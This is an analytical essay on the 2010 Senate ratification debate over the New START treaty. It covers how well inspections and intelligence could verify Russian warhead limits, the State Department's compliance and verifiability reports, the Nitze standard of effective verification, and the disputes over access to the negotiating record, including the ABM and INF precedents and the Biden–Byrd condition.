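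Under START, putting more warheads on a missile than its assigned number was itself a violation. New START limited only the total number of warheads. Suppose Russia declares 1,500 warheads, and inspectors find four on a missile that should have three. They have proved that Russia has at least 1,501, which is still within the limit.

The inspectors could estimate the number of overloaded missiles from the sample. One overloaded missile in ten checks suggests that about 10% of the force is overloaded, or 40 missiles out of 400. But ten checks are too few for a good estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for one find in ten runs from about 0.3% to 45%, or from a single missile to nearly 180. With one extra warhead on each, Russia's true total could be anywhere from 1,501 to almost 1,680. The limit lies within that range, so the inspectors would not know whether Russia had broken it.

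The Federation of American Scientists largely conceded this. It wrote that ten checks could not give a statistical picture of the whole force, and that their purpose was to confirm what Russia had declared. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also accepted that a single wrong figure might prove little. It answered this kind of doubt by pointing to repeated inspections and the effect they would have on Russian planners.

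Several bad counts would make an innocent explanation harder to believe. Repeated clean inspections would also make large-scale cheating unlikely. After ten clean checks, analysts could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 26% of the missiles were overloaded. That limit would fall to about 10% after thirty checks and about 3% after a hundred, which would take the treaty's full ten years. These figures again assume that inspectors choose missiles at random and that the level of cheating stays steady.

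The committee thought that analysts could be confident sooner if they knew Russian habits. If every missile of a certain type turned out to carry the same number of warheads, that number was probably standard practice. If the declared number was close to the most the missile could carry, there was little room to add more. Analysts could also learn a good deal about a base from a few clean visits to it.

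The deterrence argument is that Russia could lose a lot if it were caught cheating, because the United States could respond by loading more warheads onto its own missiles and bombers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected Russia to cheat only if it thought its chances of being caught were quite low. By this reasoning, a few years of clean inspections would show that there was no significant cheating, unless Russia had become "desperate or profoundly foolish."

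Bond's point about excuses weakens this argument. If Russia could explain away one bad count, the official would worry more about a second discovery than the first. With 10% of missiles overloaded, the chance of two or more discoveries is only 26% in the first year, though it rises to 82% over three years. The deterrent is weaker at first than the 65% suggests, and it becomes strong only if the inspections continue. It also depends on the US government being willing to act on evidence short of proof.

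The committee's answer to the problem of missiles away from their bases was that inspectors would notice from the missiles' identifiers, after a few visits, if certain missiles were never there. Keeping the overloaded ones away permanently would also be impractical, because missiles and submarines need regular maintenance and all crews need training away from base. This seems convincing for a large force over several years, but less so for a handful of missiles over a few months.

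Bond was right that ten inspections a year could not establish Russia's total, and Feinstein had good grounds for thinking that large, lasting violations would probably be detected. In her speech, she said that the agencies could monitor the treaty as a whole by combining inspections, notifications and satellites. She did not claim that they could count Russia's warheads against the 1,550 limit. Unless the NIE contained something that neither senator hinted at, both could have based their conclusions on it.

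### What the Intelligence Committee published in 1992

When the Senate considered the original START treaty, a member of the public could look up how well the agencies expected to monitor each of its main provisions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) gave these findings, among others:

| What the agencies had to monitor | The committee's public finding |
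|---|---|
| Deployed missiles in silos, deployed submarine missiles and heavy bombers | They could count these with "virtual certainty" |
| Deployed mobile missiles | They believed they could monitor these adequately |
| Warheads that START's rules assigned to each missile | High confidence |
| Warheads actually on a deployed missile | Intelligence alone could not monitor these reliably |
| Mobile missiles kept off their launchers | Their overall ability was "questionable" |
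| Range and arming of air-launched cruise missiles, and the number on each bomber | Relatively low confidence |

The two findings on warheads describe the problem that Feinstein and Bond argued about 18 years later. The agencies were good at monitoring the number that START limited but poor at monitoring the number that New START would limit. As an example, the committee cited the Soviet Union's declaration in September 1990 that all its deployed SS-N-18 submarine missiles carried only three warheads each. The American agencies could not determine whether this was true. The committee expected the ten warhead inspections a year that START allowed to help the agencies judge, over time, at least whether Russia was overloading its silo missiles.

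This supports Bond's claim that satellites could not monitor the warheads on Russian missiles, and Kimball's reply that without the treaty the United States would have no way to monitor them. It also offers some support for Feinstein, since the committee thought that ten inspections a year would be useful. The committee's caution about silos suggests that it expected inspections to be less useful for mobile and submarine missiles.

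In its 1992 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee also said that the NIE on START straightforwardly discussed differences between agencies on some major issues, but it did not say which agencies disagreed or about what. The committee criticised the Joint Chiefs of Staff for declining to say how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant. It would have liked them to set a threshold before the agencies published their cheating scenarios, presumably so that nobody could choose the threshold to fit the scenarios. The report also listed cases where the United States had accepted weaker verification to protect its own military programmes.

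David Boren (1992), in a floor statement with almost the same title, told the Senate that the committee he chaired had voted unanimously to issue the report. He had the public version sent to every senator and put its text in the Congressional Record. A classified version of more than 160 pages was available in the committee's offices and covered the cheating scenarios and the agencies' methods in detail.

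This was an established practice by then. The Senate Intelligence Committee had published similar findings on SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet arms treaty, in *Principal Findings by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. There the committee admitted that American monitoring had sometimes underestimated how fast the Soviet Union was deploying weapons. The committee also published findings on two treaties on underground nuclear tests, after the US and Soviet presidents signed new verification protocols for them in 1990.

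In 2010 the Foreign Relations report gave the Intelligence Committee's views only two sentences, which pointed senators to the classified letters. The public could still read the Foreign Relations Committee's own long discussion of verification and hear Feinstein and Bond explain their views on the Senate floor. But both senators were arguing for a side, and Bond spoke two months after the Foreign Relations Committee had voted, while Feinstein spoke one week before the final vote.

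The public had no set of findings that both senators accepted. A table like the one for START would have shown whether the agencies shared Bond's view of the 1,550 limit or he had gone further, and whether Feinstein's "adequate" covered warheads as well as missiles. Reporters and outside experts could also have tested the reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists corrected Bond's use of the 2 to 3% figure because he had stated it in public, but nobody outside the classified system could do the same for the arguments in either letter.

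There may have been good reasons for publishing less. The committee's leaders disagreed in 2010, so a joint text would have been harder to write than in 1992, when the vote was unanimous. Public findings can also show the other side where monitoring is weak. That danger probably seemed smaller in 1992, just after the Soviet Union collapsed. The committee said then that it would have worried much more about the gaps in monitoring if the old Soviet threat had remained. But the SALT II findings date from when the Soviet Union was still an active rival. The 1992 report also named the weak spots without explaining how the agencies worked or how someone might exploit the gaps to cheat. By 2010, its finding that intelligence alone could not count warheads had been in the Congressional Record for 18 years, so repeating it would have told Russia very little.

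## The State Department's compliance and verifiability reports

The intelligence agencies estimated how well they could monitor New START. The State Department then had to judge whether that monitoring would be good enough, and whether Russia's past conduct was a concern. It did so in two reports that the Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires, the verifiability report on the new treaty and the compliance report on earlier agreements.

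### What the law asks for

Section 306 of the act requires the secretary of state to tell Congress how far the United States can verify each part of an arms control agreement. The secretary must assume that the other country could use any concealment the agreement does not expressly forbid, and could change its standard practices to make verification harder. The section does not require the department to reveal sensitive intelligence sources or methods.

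The assumption in section 306 is stricter than some of the reasoning in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee expected analysts to gain confidence from Russian practices, such as loading the same number of warheads on every missile of one type. A secretary of state who followed section 306 would have to assume that Russia could change those practices.

Section 403 requires an annual compliance report. The secretary of state prepares it, and the director of national intelligence must concur, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted. The main text should be unclassified, with classified annexes where necessary. In 2010 the public got an unclassified compliance report but saw only fragments of the verifiability report.

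Neither report was independent of the administration that wanted the treaty. In *Congressional Testimony on the New START Treaty* (2010), Gottemoeller introduced herself to the Armed Services Committee as the treaty's chief negotiator. Two weeks earlier, she had testified at the closed hearing on monitoring as the assistant secretary of state for verification and compliance. The same official had therefore negotiated the treaty and was responsible for judging whether the United States could verify it. She knew the text better than almost anyone but had little reason to look for faults in it.

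### Five years without a compliance report

The Senate received a compliance report in 2005 and then none until July 2010. The gap covered most of George W. Bush's second term and the first year and a half of Obama's presidency. Some work on the missing reports had evidently been done, because on 20 July The Washington Times (2010) quoted Paula DeSutter, a former State Department official who had worked on them.

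On 29 June 2010, every Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee except Richard Lugar wrote to John Kerry. The seven senators were Bob Corker, Johnny Isakson, James Risch, Jim DeMint, John Barrasso, Roger Wicker and James Inhofe. They said that the Senate had not received the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the verifiability report or five compliance reports. Without the compliance reports, they could not tell whether Russia had behaved better since 2005. They also objected to Kerry's plan to hold the committee's vote before the August recess.

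According to Kerry, the NIE arrived the next day, the compliance report on 2 July and the verifiability report on 12 July. The senators' complaint was accurate when they made it but out of date within two weeks. The letter may have hurried the State Department, but it probably did little to speed up the NIE, which the agencies had finished drafting that month.

Accounts differ slightly on how many compliance reports there were and when they arrived. The senators were waiting for five reports, and The Washington Times wrote on 20 July that the Senate had received those for 2006 to 2010 "last week", which would be later than Kerry's date. The Foreign Relations Committee described a single report that covered START disputes from 2005 until the treaty expired. Perhaps the department combined the missing years into one report, and the committee received it before other senators did.

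In its report, the committee's majority replied in effect that the documents had arrived in time, since the committee had reviewed all three and discussed them at the closed hearing on 14 July. It did not defend the delay. Kerry moved the vote to 16 September, which gave members nine weeks with the verifiability report instead of the three or so they would have had if the vote had come before the recess.

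In another letter to Kerry, dated 28 July 2010, Republicans no longer listed the NIE or the State Department's reports as missing. They complained instead that answers to many of their written questions had arrived only the day before, and that they had not seen the negotiating record. Corker and Isakson, who had signed the June letter, voted for the treaty in September. The five other signatories opposed it and, in their minority views, again accused the administration of holding back reports.

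Extra reading time could not fully make up for the delay. Robert Gates, Admiral Mullen and General Chilton had all testified in open session to the Foreign Relations Committee in May and June, before senators had any of the three documents, so members could not ask them about the findings. The Armed Services Committee held an open hearing with Chilton on 20 July, eight days after the verifiability report arrived, and John McCain used the report to ask an awkward question.

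### Russia's record under START

One complaint in the 2005 compliance report bore directly on New START. The State Department said that Russian warhead covers, and the way crews fitted them, had in some cases "hampered U.S. inspectors" trying to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than START assigned to it. According to The Washington Times, the department also complained that Russia had failed to account for road-mobile missiles, refused to let inspectors measure missile canisters and failed to provide missile-test data.

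The department was more positive in 2010. It found that Russia had kept within START's central limits for all 15 years of the treaty, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2010). But some disputes were still open when the treaty expired. Gottemoeller said that the two governments had settled the most important ones before they began to negotiate New START, and that none had amounted to an allegation of cheating (*U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*, The Moscow Times, 2010).

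She gave two examples of settled disputes. One was over the movement of launchers for the SS-27, a Russian mobile missile, and the other was over warhead inspections on certain missiles. She said the rest were minor technical matters and that Russia had complaints about the United States too. The Arms Control Association (2010) used her account to dispute press reports that the department had found Russia in violation of START.

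Opponents of the treaty read the same reports differently. The five Republicans who signed the minority views wrote that Russia had "repeatedly violated" START until the day it expired, and cited both the 2005 and the 2010 reports. Bond told the Senate that Russia had violated, or was still violating, important parts of most of its main arms control treaties, including START, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Open Skies treaty on observation flights. He argued that the worse a country's record, the stronger the verification of any new treaty must be, and he urged colleagues to read the classified versions of the reports.

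The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "cheating". For Gottemoeller, cheating implied an intention to undermine the treaty. A country can break an inspection rule without that intention, for example because its officers dislike showing warheads to foreigners. Bond and the minority counted breaking the rule as cheating, whatever the intention.

The committee's majority agreed with Gottemoeller. Over 15 years, the commission that handled START's problems had produced 55 agreements and 40 joint statements. Its members had argued about where weapons could be, how to destroy them and how to run inspections, but not about how many missiles each country had. The majority thought these disputes arose mostly because Russia wanted to avoid the expense of following the rules. Russia had listed some weapons as eliminated without completing the full procedure, although both sides knew they no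 longer worked. The United States had avoided the same expense by leaving retired bombers to rust in Arizona and still counting them under the treaty.

The majority's explanation is plausible for the disputes over scrapping weapons, but less so for the warhead covers, which had no obvious connection to cost. Russia's good record on START's central limits does not resolve the question, because Russia could respect START's assigned warhead numbers while making it hard for inspectors to see the actual warheads, whose number New START would limit.

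Gottemoeller's and the committee's accounts of the covers also differed slightly. She said the two sides had resolved the significant disputes over warhead inspections, while the committee wrote that years of talks had resolved "many, but not all" of the disputes about covers. Both statements could be true if only minor disputes remained. The classified compliance report presumably had the details, which would have helped a senator decide whether New START's new rules on covers addressed the right problem.

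### What counts as effective verification

A country's bad compliance record matters less if it could gain nothing by cheating. This idea is part of Paul Nitze's standard of effective verification, which requires the United States to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit.

The standard in effect compares the time the United States needs to detect a violation (*d*) and respond to it (*r*) with the time the cheater needs to gain a military benefit (*b*). A treaty is effectively verifiable if *d* + *r* is less than *b* for every violation large enough to bring such a benefit.

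A government can improve its position in three ways. Better satellites and more inspections shorten *d*. A reserve of warheads that crews can load quickly shortens *r*. Submarines that the other side cannot find lengthen *b*, perhaps without limit, because extra warheads don't help it hit them.

Good monitoring is therefore only one way to pass the test. A government can fail the test even after finding a violation. According to the Foreign Relations Committee, the United States could do little about the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks.

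Gates used a similar standard in a letter to Kerry dated 30 July 2010. He called it "a key criterion" that the United States should be able to detect and respond to a militarily significant violation well before it threatened national security. His test was whether the United States would be in danger, rather than whether the cheater would benefit, as Nitze had asked. The two tests could give different results, because Russia might gain politically from a larger arsenal that posed no new military threat. Gates addressed that case separately, saying the United States could respond by putting submarines and bombers on higher alert and loading more warheads.

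The committee noticed that Nitze had left out deterrence. In its view, the best verification deters the other side from cheating. But officials can rarely measure this effect, because they would have to know what Russian leaders would have done without the inspections.

### If cheating would not matter, why have a treaty?

In the verifiability report, the State Department wrote that Russian cheating would have "little effect if any" on the assured second-strike capabilities of US forces. A second strike is retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack, and the ability to carry one out deters such an attack. The department added that even large-scale cheating would not affect the ability of American submarines and heavy bombers to survive and respond.

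James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, repeated this almost word for word at the Armed Services hearing on 20 July, according to the transcript in U.S. Strategic Command's *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee* (2010). His wording was more precise than that of the passage Bond later quoted from the report, because he referred to submarines "at sea" and bombers on "alert". Both qualifications matter. A submarine in port is an easy target, and Edward Warner, the Defense Department's representative at the talks, had told the Foreign Relations Committee that neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day. The claim therefore depended, on an ordinary day, on the submarines at sea.

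The claim about submarines is strong, because even with 500 extra warheads Russia would not know where to aim them. Gates also wrote that cheating would only marginally affect the survival of American land-based missiles. A rough calculation suggests why. Russia's legal limit of 1,550 warheads already allowed it more than three for each of the 420 missiles the United States planned to keep. An extra 200 would raise that to about four, which would make little difference to silos already at risk.

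McCain asked Chilton at the hearing whether he agreed with the State Department. Chilton said he did, and McCain replied, "what's the point in having a treaty?" Chilton then said cheating would have an effect, but the United States was in a good position and would detect significant cheating. Bond raised the same objection to the Senate in November, asking what the treaty was worth if no amount of cheating was militarily significant.

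The question was fair, because the department's finding makes the standard too easy to meet. If no violation could be militarily significant, every treaty is effectively verifiable, even one with no inspections. The finding would also hold without New START, since the same submarines would be at sea. It shows that the United States would run little military risk by joining the treaty, but it is not a reason to join.

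Supporters also argued that the treaty helped American military planning. Miller said that without its inspections and data, planners would have to assume the worst about Russian forces, which would be expensive and could be destabilising. Chilton had made a similar point to the Foreign Relations Committee, warning that the United States might build too little or too much. On this view, the treaty's main benefit was information, and cheating would do harm by making that information false. Even if extra warheads left the submarines safe, they might lead the Pentagon to plan for the wrong Russian force.

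Gates answered on political grounds in his letter, writing that cheating could destroy the treaty, make later agreements impossible and damage cooperation with Russia on other matters. Bond similarly warned that a large breakout would have a "seismic" effect on relations between the two powers and lead to extreme instability. Both men agreed that cheating could matter a great deal without threatening the submarines. Bond's objection is therefore stronger against the verifiability report's finding alone than against the administration's whole case.

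The administration had another difficulty that Bond did not raise. Mullen had said that a smaller American force would be enough if Russia also came down to the treaty's ceiling. The Republican minority cited this and called Russian compliance one of three optimistic assumptions behind the military's support. But if cheating would have almost no effect, it is not obvious why the planners needed the assumption. They may have had wider aims than retaliation, such as reassuring allies or keeping the two forces roughly equal. The Strategic Command analysis that Republicans had asked for might have settled the question.

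### How parts of the secret report became public

The verifiability report was classified as a whole but had unclassified passages. The Washington Times obtained one and quoted it on 20 July, the day of the hearing. McCain asked about the finding in that passage in open session that day, and Miller gave it in his testimony. The article also said the NIE had raised questions about whether the United States could detect cheating, but it quoted nothing from the NIE on that point.

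The Gates letter took longer to become public. Gates wrote it partly to answer McCain and sent it to Kerry as a classified document. The Pentagon declassified the two-page letter on 8 September with one paragraph blacked out (Associated Press, 2010). Other members of the Foreign Relations Committee and the Armed Services Committee received it the same day. That was 50 days after McCain had asked his question in public and eight days before the Foreign Relations vote.

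| Date (2010) | What became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Cheating would have little effect on the ability to retaliate, and Russia's gain from it was "questionable" | Open hearing and The Washington Times |
| 8 September | The Gates letter without one paragraph, and a line from the verifiability report on the high costs and risks of cheating for Russia | Pentagon declassification and the Associated Press |
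| 1 October | The unclassified text of the Gates letter | Appendix to the Foreign Relations Committee's report |
| 18 November | Submarines and bombers would be unaffected by "even large-scale cheating" | Bond's speech in the Senate |

Supporters and opponents both publicised the finding on military effects because each side thought it helped their case. As a result, the public learned a good deal about the effects of Russian cheating but very little about whether the United States would notice it. The newspaper did report the department's view that satellites would help deter cheating and that the treaty would improve understanding of Russian forces, but readers could not tell from either point how likely the United States was to find extra warheads.

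### What outsiders could check in the Gates letter

Gates wrote that Russia would "not be able to achieve militarily significant cheating or breakout", and that the Joint Chiefs and Chilton agreed. His reasons were the treaty's verification measures and the ability of American forces to survive an attack. An outside expert could examine the second reason fairly well, because the planned numbers of submarines, missiles and bombers were public. So was the plan to deploy many missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, which left room to add warheads.

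The first reason was much harder to test. Gates based his assessment on the NIE, which outsiders could not read, and the public text did not show how much his conclusion depended on verification and how much on the submarines. If it depended almost entirely on the submarines, it would have held even if the monitoring was poor.

The letter also lacked the figures needed to apply the effective verification standard. Gates did not say how many extra warheads would be militarily significant, how long the agencies would take to detect them or how long the United States would need to load its own. Readers learned that *d* + *r* was less than *b* in the race described above, but not the value of any of the three. The missing paragraph may have contained some of these figures. There were good reasons to keep them secret, since a Russian planner who knew the threshold and the likely delay could design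 a violation to stay below the threshold and finish within the delay.

Senators were better placed to judge Gates's summary because they could compare it with the NIE and the full verifiability report. Their reactions gave outsiders some indirect evidence. Bond had read the intelligence, opposed the treaty and had a strong motive to attack the Pentagon's conclusion. In his speech he disputed what it implied about the treaty's value but did not deny that the submarines would survive, which makes the finding on submarines more credible. On detection, he said publicly that the United States could not reliably verify the warhead limit, but he left the supporting details in his classified letter. Outsiders could not check those details or Gates's missing paragraph.

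## The dispute over the negotiating record

By mid-July 2010 senators had the intelligence estimate and both State Department reports, but the administration was refusing to show them the negotiating record, its internal file of cables, memoranda and drafts from the talks with Russia. Republican senators wanted to know whether American negotiators had privately promised to hold back on missile defence, and whether the treaty required conventionally armed missiles to count towards its limits.

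### What the file contains

Reif (2010), who worked for an arms control group, opposed releasing the New START negotiating record in *Sharing New START's Negotiating Record Is Unwarranted*. Reif described the record as a large collection of draft texts, statements from formal sessions, and memoranda of conversations between delegates.

A senator who served on a Republican task force wrote in The New York Review of Books in February 1988 that nobody tapes the negotiating meetings. An American delegate writes a memorandum of what each side said from memory, often hours or days later, and the other government never sees most of these memoranda. A memorandum therefore shows what an American remembered a Soviet delegate saying, which may differ from what the Soviet delegate meant.

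Drafts that one delegation handed to the other are better evidence. If one side proposed a clause and the other rejected it, the drafts show this without relying on anyone's memory. But the senator thought these papers were a very small part of any record.

### What senators hoped to find

The treaty mentioned missile defence twice. Its preamble recognised an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons, and Article V barred both countries from converting launchers for long-range missiles into launchers for defensive interceptors, or the reverse. On 7 April 2010, the day before the signing, Russia issued a statement suggesting that it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its nuclear forces.

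The two governments then described the treaty differently. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said that it contained a legally binding link between arms reductions and restraint on missile defence. Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, said that it did not restrict planned American defences. Holmes (2010), in *New START negotiations*, noted that the State Department soon narrowed this claim, saying that the treaty did not stop the United States from deploying "the most effective missile defenses possible". The administration used the same wording on 17 May in its answer to a *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Request for Information* (2010).

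Holmes, a former State Department official at the conservative Heritage Foundation, suspected that the new wording left room for practical limits. A simpler explanation for the wording is the ban on converting launchers. The ban was a real restriction, but officials testified that building a new interceptor launcher was about $20 million cheaper than converting an old one, so they could say that the ban did not rule out anything they wanted.

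There were also reports that negotiators had told the Russians the United States would not put strategic missile defences in Europe. Reif traced one report to a Russian official who had spoken off the record to a commentator and could not quote a clear American promise. This was thin evidence, but senators could not check it against the American notes.

The question about conventional missiles concerned "prompt global strike", a plan for long-range non-nuclear weapons that could quickly hit a target anywhere. The executive branch had told the Senate that long-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads would count under the treaty's limits. Five Republicans wrote in their minority views, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, that it was unclear whether the treaty's terms required this or the negotiators had merely intended it. The negotiating record might have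 shown how the rule came about, but it was less likely to show that the rule was mistaken, because the administration and the committee's majority both read the limits this way, and START had not distinguished between nuclear and conventional warheads either.

The administration did disclose one piece of the talks on this subject, telling the Senate that American delegates had said they would not treat certain future non-nuclear weapons as "new kinds of strategic offensive arms" under the treaty. The committee turned that position into an understanding to be sent to Russia. But the passage it quoted does not include a Russian reply, and senators could probably have found one only in the negotiating record.

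### The requests and the summary

Six Republican senators asked Obama for the negotiating record on 6 May, a week before he submitted the treaty to the Senate. Reif took the timing as a sign that they wanted to cause delay. But the two presidents had signed the treaty four weeks earlier and Russia had already issued its statement on missile defence, so the senators had reason to ask questions before the treaty was submitted.

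According to Holmes, Clinton testified that month that the request was unprecedented. By late June the administration was refusing it, as the Heritage Foundation's *Obama's Odd Arms-Control Secrecy* (2010) complained. Republicans repeated the request in their June letter to Kerry. In their 28 July letter, they asked for the access the Senate had received for four earlier agreements: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, START and the nuclear test ban treaty. They did not say what the Senate had seen in each case.

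The two sides argued in public at an Armed Services hearing the next day. John McCain said that officials had originally told senators the treaty would not mention missile defence. He insisted on seeing the record, "specifically those parts dealing with the ambiguous references to missile defense". According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Concerns Could Stall New START* (2010), Rose Gottemoeller replied that administrations had rarely shared a full record, and generally did so to clarify a treaty after its approval. AFP's *US defends nuclear treaty with Russia against critics* (2010) also quotes her as telling the senators that there were no secret deals "on missile defense nor on any other issue".

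On 3 August the administration sent a classified summary of the record on missile defence. Kerry called it "thorough", according to Inside Defense. The summary covered the subject McCain had named, but officials had chosen what went into it. It did not address the question about conventional missiles.

Corker and Isakson supported the treaty without seeing the full negotiating record, but the five Republicans who wrote the minority views called it "perplexing" that the administration would not share the record if it had given nothing away. They argued that opening the record could have settled many of their concerns quickly if it matched the official description. But settling those concerns would have required senators to agree on what the record meant, and they had failed to agree the last time they read a negotiating record in a dispute about missile defence.

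### The ABM record

The 1972 ABM Treaty severely limited defences against long-range missiles. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme that would include weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test defences based on new technologies, contradicting what the executive branch had said for 13 years.

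*The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden and John Ritch, gives a detailed account of what followed. They were not neutral, because Biden led part of the Senate's resistance and Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee. The new interpretation came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. He said the secret negotiating record showed that the Soviet Union had never agreed to a ban on testing such defences. Senators could not answer him without seeing the same papers.

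In August 1986 Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to release the part of the ABM treaty's negotiating record on developing and testing "exotic" defences to senators and a small group of staff (Stars and Stripes' *Senate granted access to ABM treaty records*, 1986). Sam Nunn, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said that a refusal would have threatened the Senate's constitutional role as a "co-equal partner" in making treaties. Reif and others date the access to 1987, but the Senate already had the papers when Alton Frye, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote about them in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* in November 1986.

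Nunn put his conclusions in the Congressional Record on 11 March 1987, according to its index entry *Antiballistic Missile Treaty*. Biden and Ritch thought his study overwhelmingly refuted Sofaer. Holmes wrote in 2010 that the negotiating record had not disproved the administration's case. The senator in The New York Review of Books said that Nunn and Sofaer had each found support in the negotiating record and that using it had "resolved nothing".

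The public record of 1972 was more decisive. Sofaer had claimed that testimony from the Senate's original hearings supported the new interpretation, but he later had to withdraw the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. Frye recalled that Senator Henry Jackson had established at those hearings that the United States could test lasers at agreed sites on the ground but not in space. Senator James Buckley had voted against the treaty for that reason. In 1987 Congress passed an amendment blocking tests that only the new interpretation would have allowed.

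By then Sofaer was also arguing that a president could ignore much of what an earlier administration had told the Senate about a treaty. Senators called this the Sofaer Doctrine. Frye warned that it would invite presidents to tell the Senate whatever it wanted to hear and choose another interpretation later.

### The INF record

The doctrine made senators unwilling to take the administration's word about the next treaty. In autumn 1987, the two governments had nearly agreed on the INF Treaty, which would ban ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. Nunn, by then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Reagan that the Senate would not approve the treaty without reviewing the detailed record of six years of talks.

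The White House replied that it had already sent Congress 120 reports of seven or eight pages each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Says Congress Has Arms Data*. The White House also said it could not yet provide the negotiating record because nobody had signed a treaty.

The Senate got access to the negotiating record before it voted. In a 10 June 1988 message to the Senate, published by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan said that his administration had opened the whole record, in 31 bound volumes, and answered more than 1,300 written questions. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) doubted that any senator went through the volumes.

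Clinton was therefore wrong if she said that the 2010 request had no precedent. Gottemoeller's more careful statement fits the ABM Treaty, whose record senators saw 14 years after approving the treaty, but clearly not the INF Treaty. Reif argued that neither case should guide the Senate, because Reagan's attempt to reinterpret the ABM Treaty had caused both requests. The situation in 2010 was different, since nobody in Obama's administration was using a secret file to change what a treaty meant. But that does not show that senators can need a record only when an administration is doing so.

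### The 1988 condition

Nunn also wanted a guarantee that no later official could disown the testimony on the INF Treaty. In early February 1988 he stopped hearing administration witnesses until he got one. Shultz promised in a letter that all their authorised testimony would be "authoritative". But he limited the promise to that treaty and did not bind future presidents, as the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Yields in Arms Treaty Dispute* (1988) explained.

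Biden wanted a binding rule, and the Senate attached one to its consent on 27 May. It became known as the Biden–Byrd condition, after him and Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader. Biden later said in a debate printed in the Congressional Record that Byrd's name should come first, because he himself had spent seven months in hospital while the Senate considered the treaty.

The condition has four parts:

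- The United States must interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent.
- That understanding rests first on the treaty's text and the resolution of ratification, and then on authoritative statements that the executive made to the Senate about what the text meant.
- The United States may adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or if a statute authorises it.
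- Where the president and the Senate had no shared understanding, US law decides.

The list does not include the negotiating record. Reagan objected that the Senate was ranking statements by American officials above the negotiating record, both parties' intentions and their later conduct. A treaty might then have different meanings in international and American law. He also denied that a Senate condition could change the president's constitutional powers, though he expected no practical trouble over the INF Treaty.

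In 2010 the Senate reaffirmed the 1988 condition in a declaration attached to its consent to New START. The Foreign Relations Committee explained that the condition already applied to every treaty, so the Senate did not need to impose it again.

The rule makes the record less important in deciding what a treaty means under American law. Suppose a negotiator had privately told the Russians that the United States would build no more than 50 interceptors, while Clinton told the Senate that the treaty set no such limit. A later president could not use the private remark to reinterpret the treaty. Reif quotes the Foreign Relations Committee, which concluded in 1988 that the INF record "need not have been examined" because of the condition.

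But Russia never agreed to the condition and could still accuse the United States of breaking its word. This worried Holmes, who expected Russia to cite any such assurance if the United States later expanded its defences in Europe. The condition would give the president a legal answer, but senators would have approved the treaty without knowing to expect the dispute.

Senators could also reduce that danger through the 2010 resolution. It included an understanding that the treaty did not limit missile defence deployment, apart from the ban on converting launchers, and that Russia's statement of 7 April created no legal obligation for the United States. The president had to include this understanding in the document he delivered to Russia to bring the treaty into force. Russia would then know how the United States read the treaty before becoming bound by it, and would find it harder to rely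 on a private remark later. This protected the Senate's position without anyone having to find the right memorandum, but senators could not learn from it whether a promise existed.

The 1988 condition also weakened the case for using the negotiating record to settle whether conventional missiles would count toward the treaty's limits. Officials had told the Senate that they would, and under the condition such a statement takes precedence over anything in the negotiators' notes. The Senate could have adopted a different reading in its resolution, as the minority wanted, but Russia would have had good reason to object.

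Even so, the 1988 committee thought the Senate should consult negotiating records on provisions that "may appear ambiguous or about which questions may arise". Reif argued that New START was not ambiguous on missile defence. He may have been right about the text, but the second half of the committee's test is broad, and the public disagreement between Clinton and Lavrov seems enough to meet it.

### The separate talks on missile defence

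Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, and Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, had been leading separate talks that included missile defence. On 18 October, a month after the committee's vote, Republican senators Jeff Sessions, James Inhofe, David Vitter, John Cornyn, Roger Wicker and John Thune wrote to Clinton to request documents and transcripts from those talks. They suggested that a refusal could affect the coming debate on New START.

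The Washington Times (2010) reported the letter and set out the conflicting statements that had led to it:

| Date (2010) | What officials said, or what the newspaper reported |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The newspaper reported that American officials had given Russia a draft agreement on missile defence |
| 17 June | Clinton told Inhofe in writing that the talks had covered cooperation on missile defence, but did not answer directly whether there was a pact |
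| Later in June | Clinton told a Senate hearing that there was "no secret deal" and no plan to limit American defences |
| 8 July | A Russian general said that work on an agreement was under way, and denied it hours later |
| 1 October | Lavrov said that a joint document on the risks of missile proliferation was nearly ready |
| After the senators' letter | P.J. Crowley, the State Department's spokesman, said "we are not pursuing a missile defense agreement with Russia" |

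Crowley said that the two governments were preparing only a classified joint assessment of missile threats. The senators argued that a 1961 arms control law barred the administration from agreeing to limit missile defences without following the rules for treaties. Spring (2010), in *Protective Agreement to Limit Missile Defense and Space Systems Should Delay New START*, agreed and added that calling an agreement "cooperation" would not exempt it from the law if it limited American forces.

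At the end of November, The Washington Times (2010) obtained a four-page report circulating in Congress. According to the report, American officials had met the Russians four times and had presented a draft Ballistic Missile Defense Cooperation Agreement in the spring. The State Department then acknowledged the negotiations in a fact sheet, and said the draft stated that the agreement would not limit either country's missile defences in number, quality, location or "any other way". In *Another Shoe Drops on New START*, Dodge and Graham (2010) complained that senators who had asked for the documents had received only summaries.

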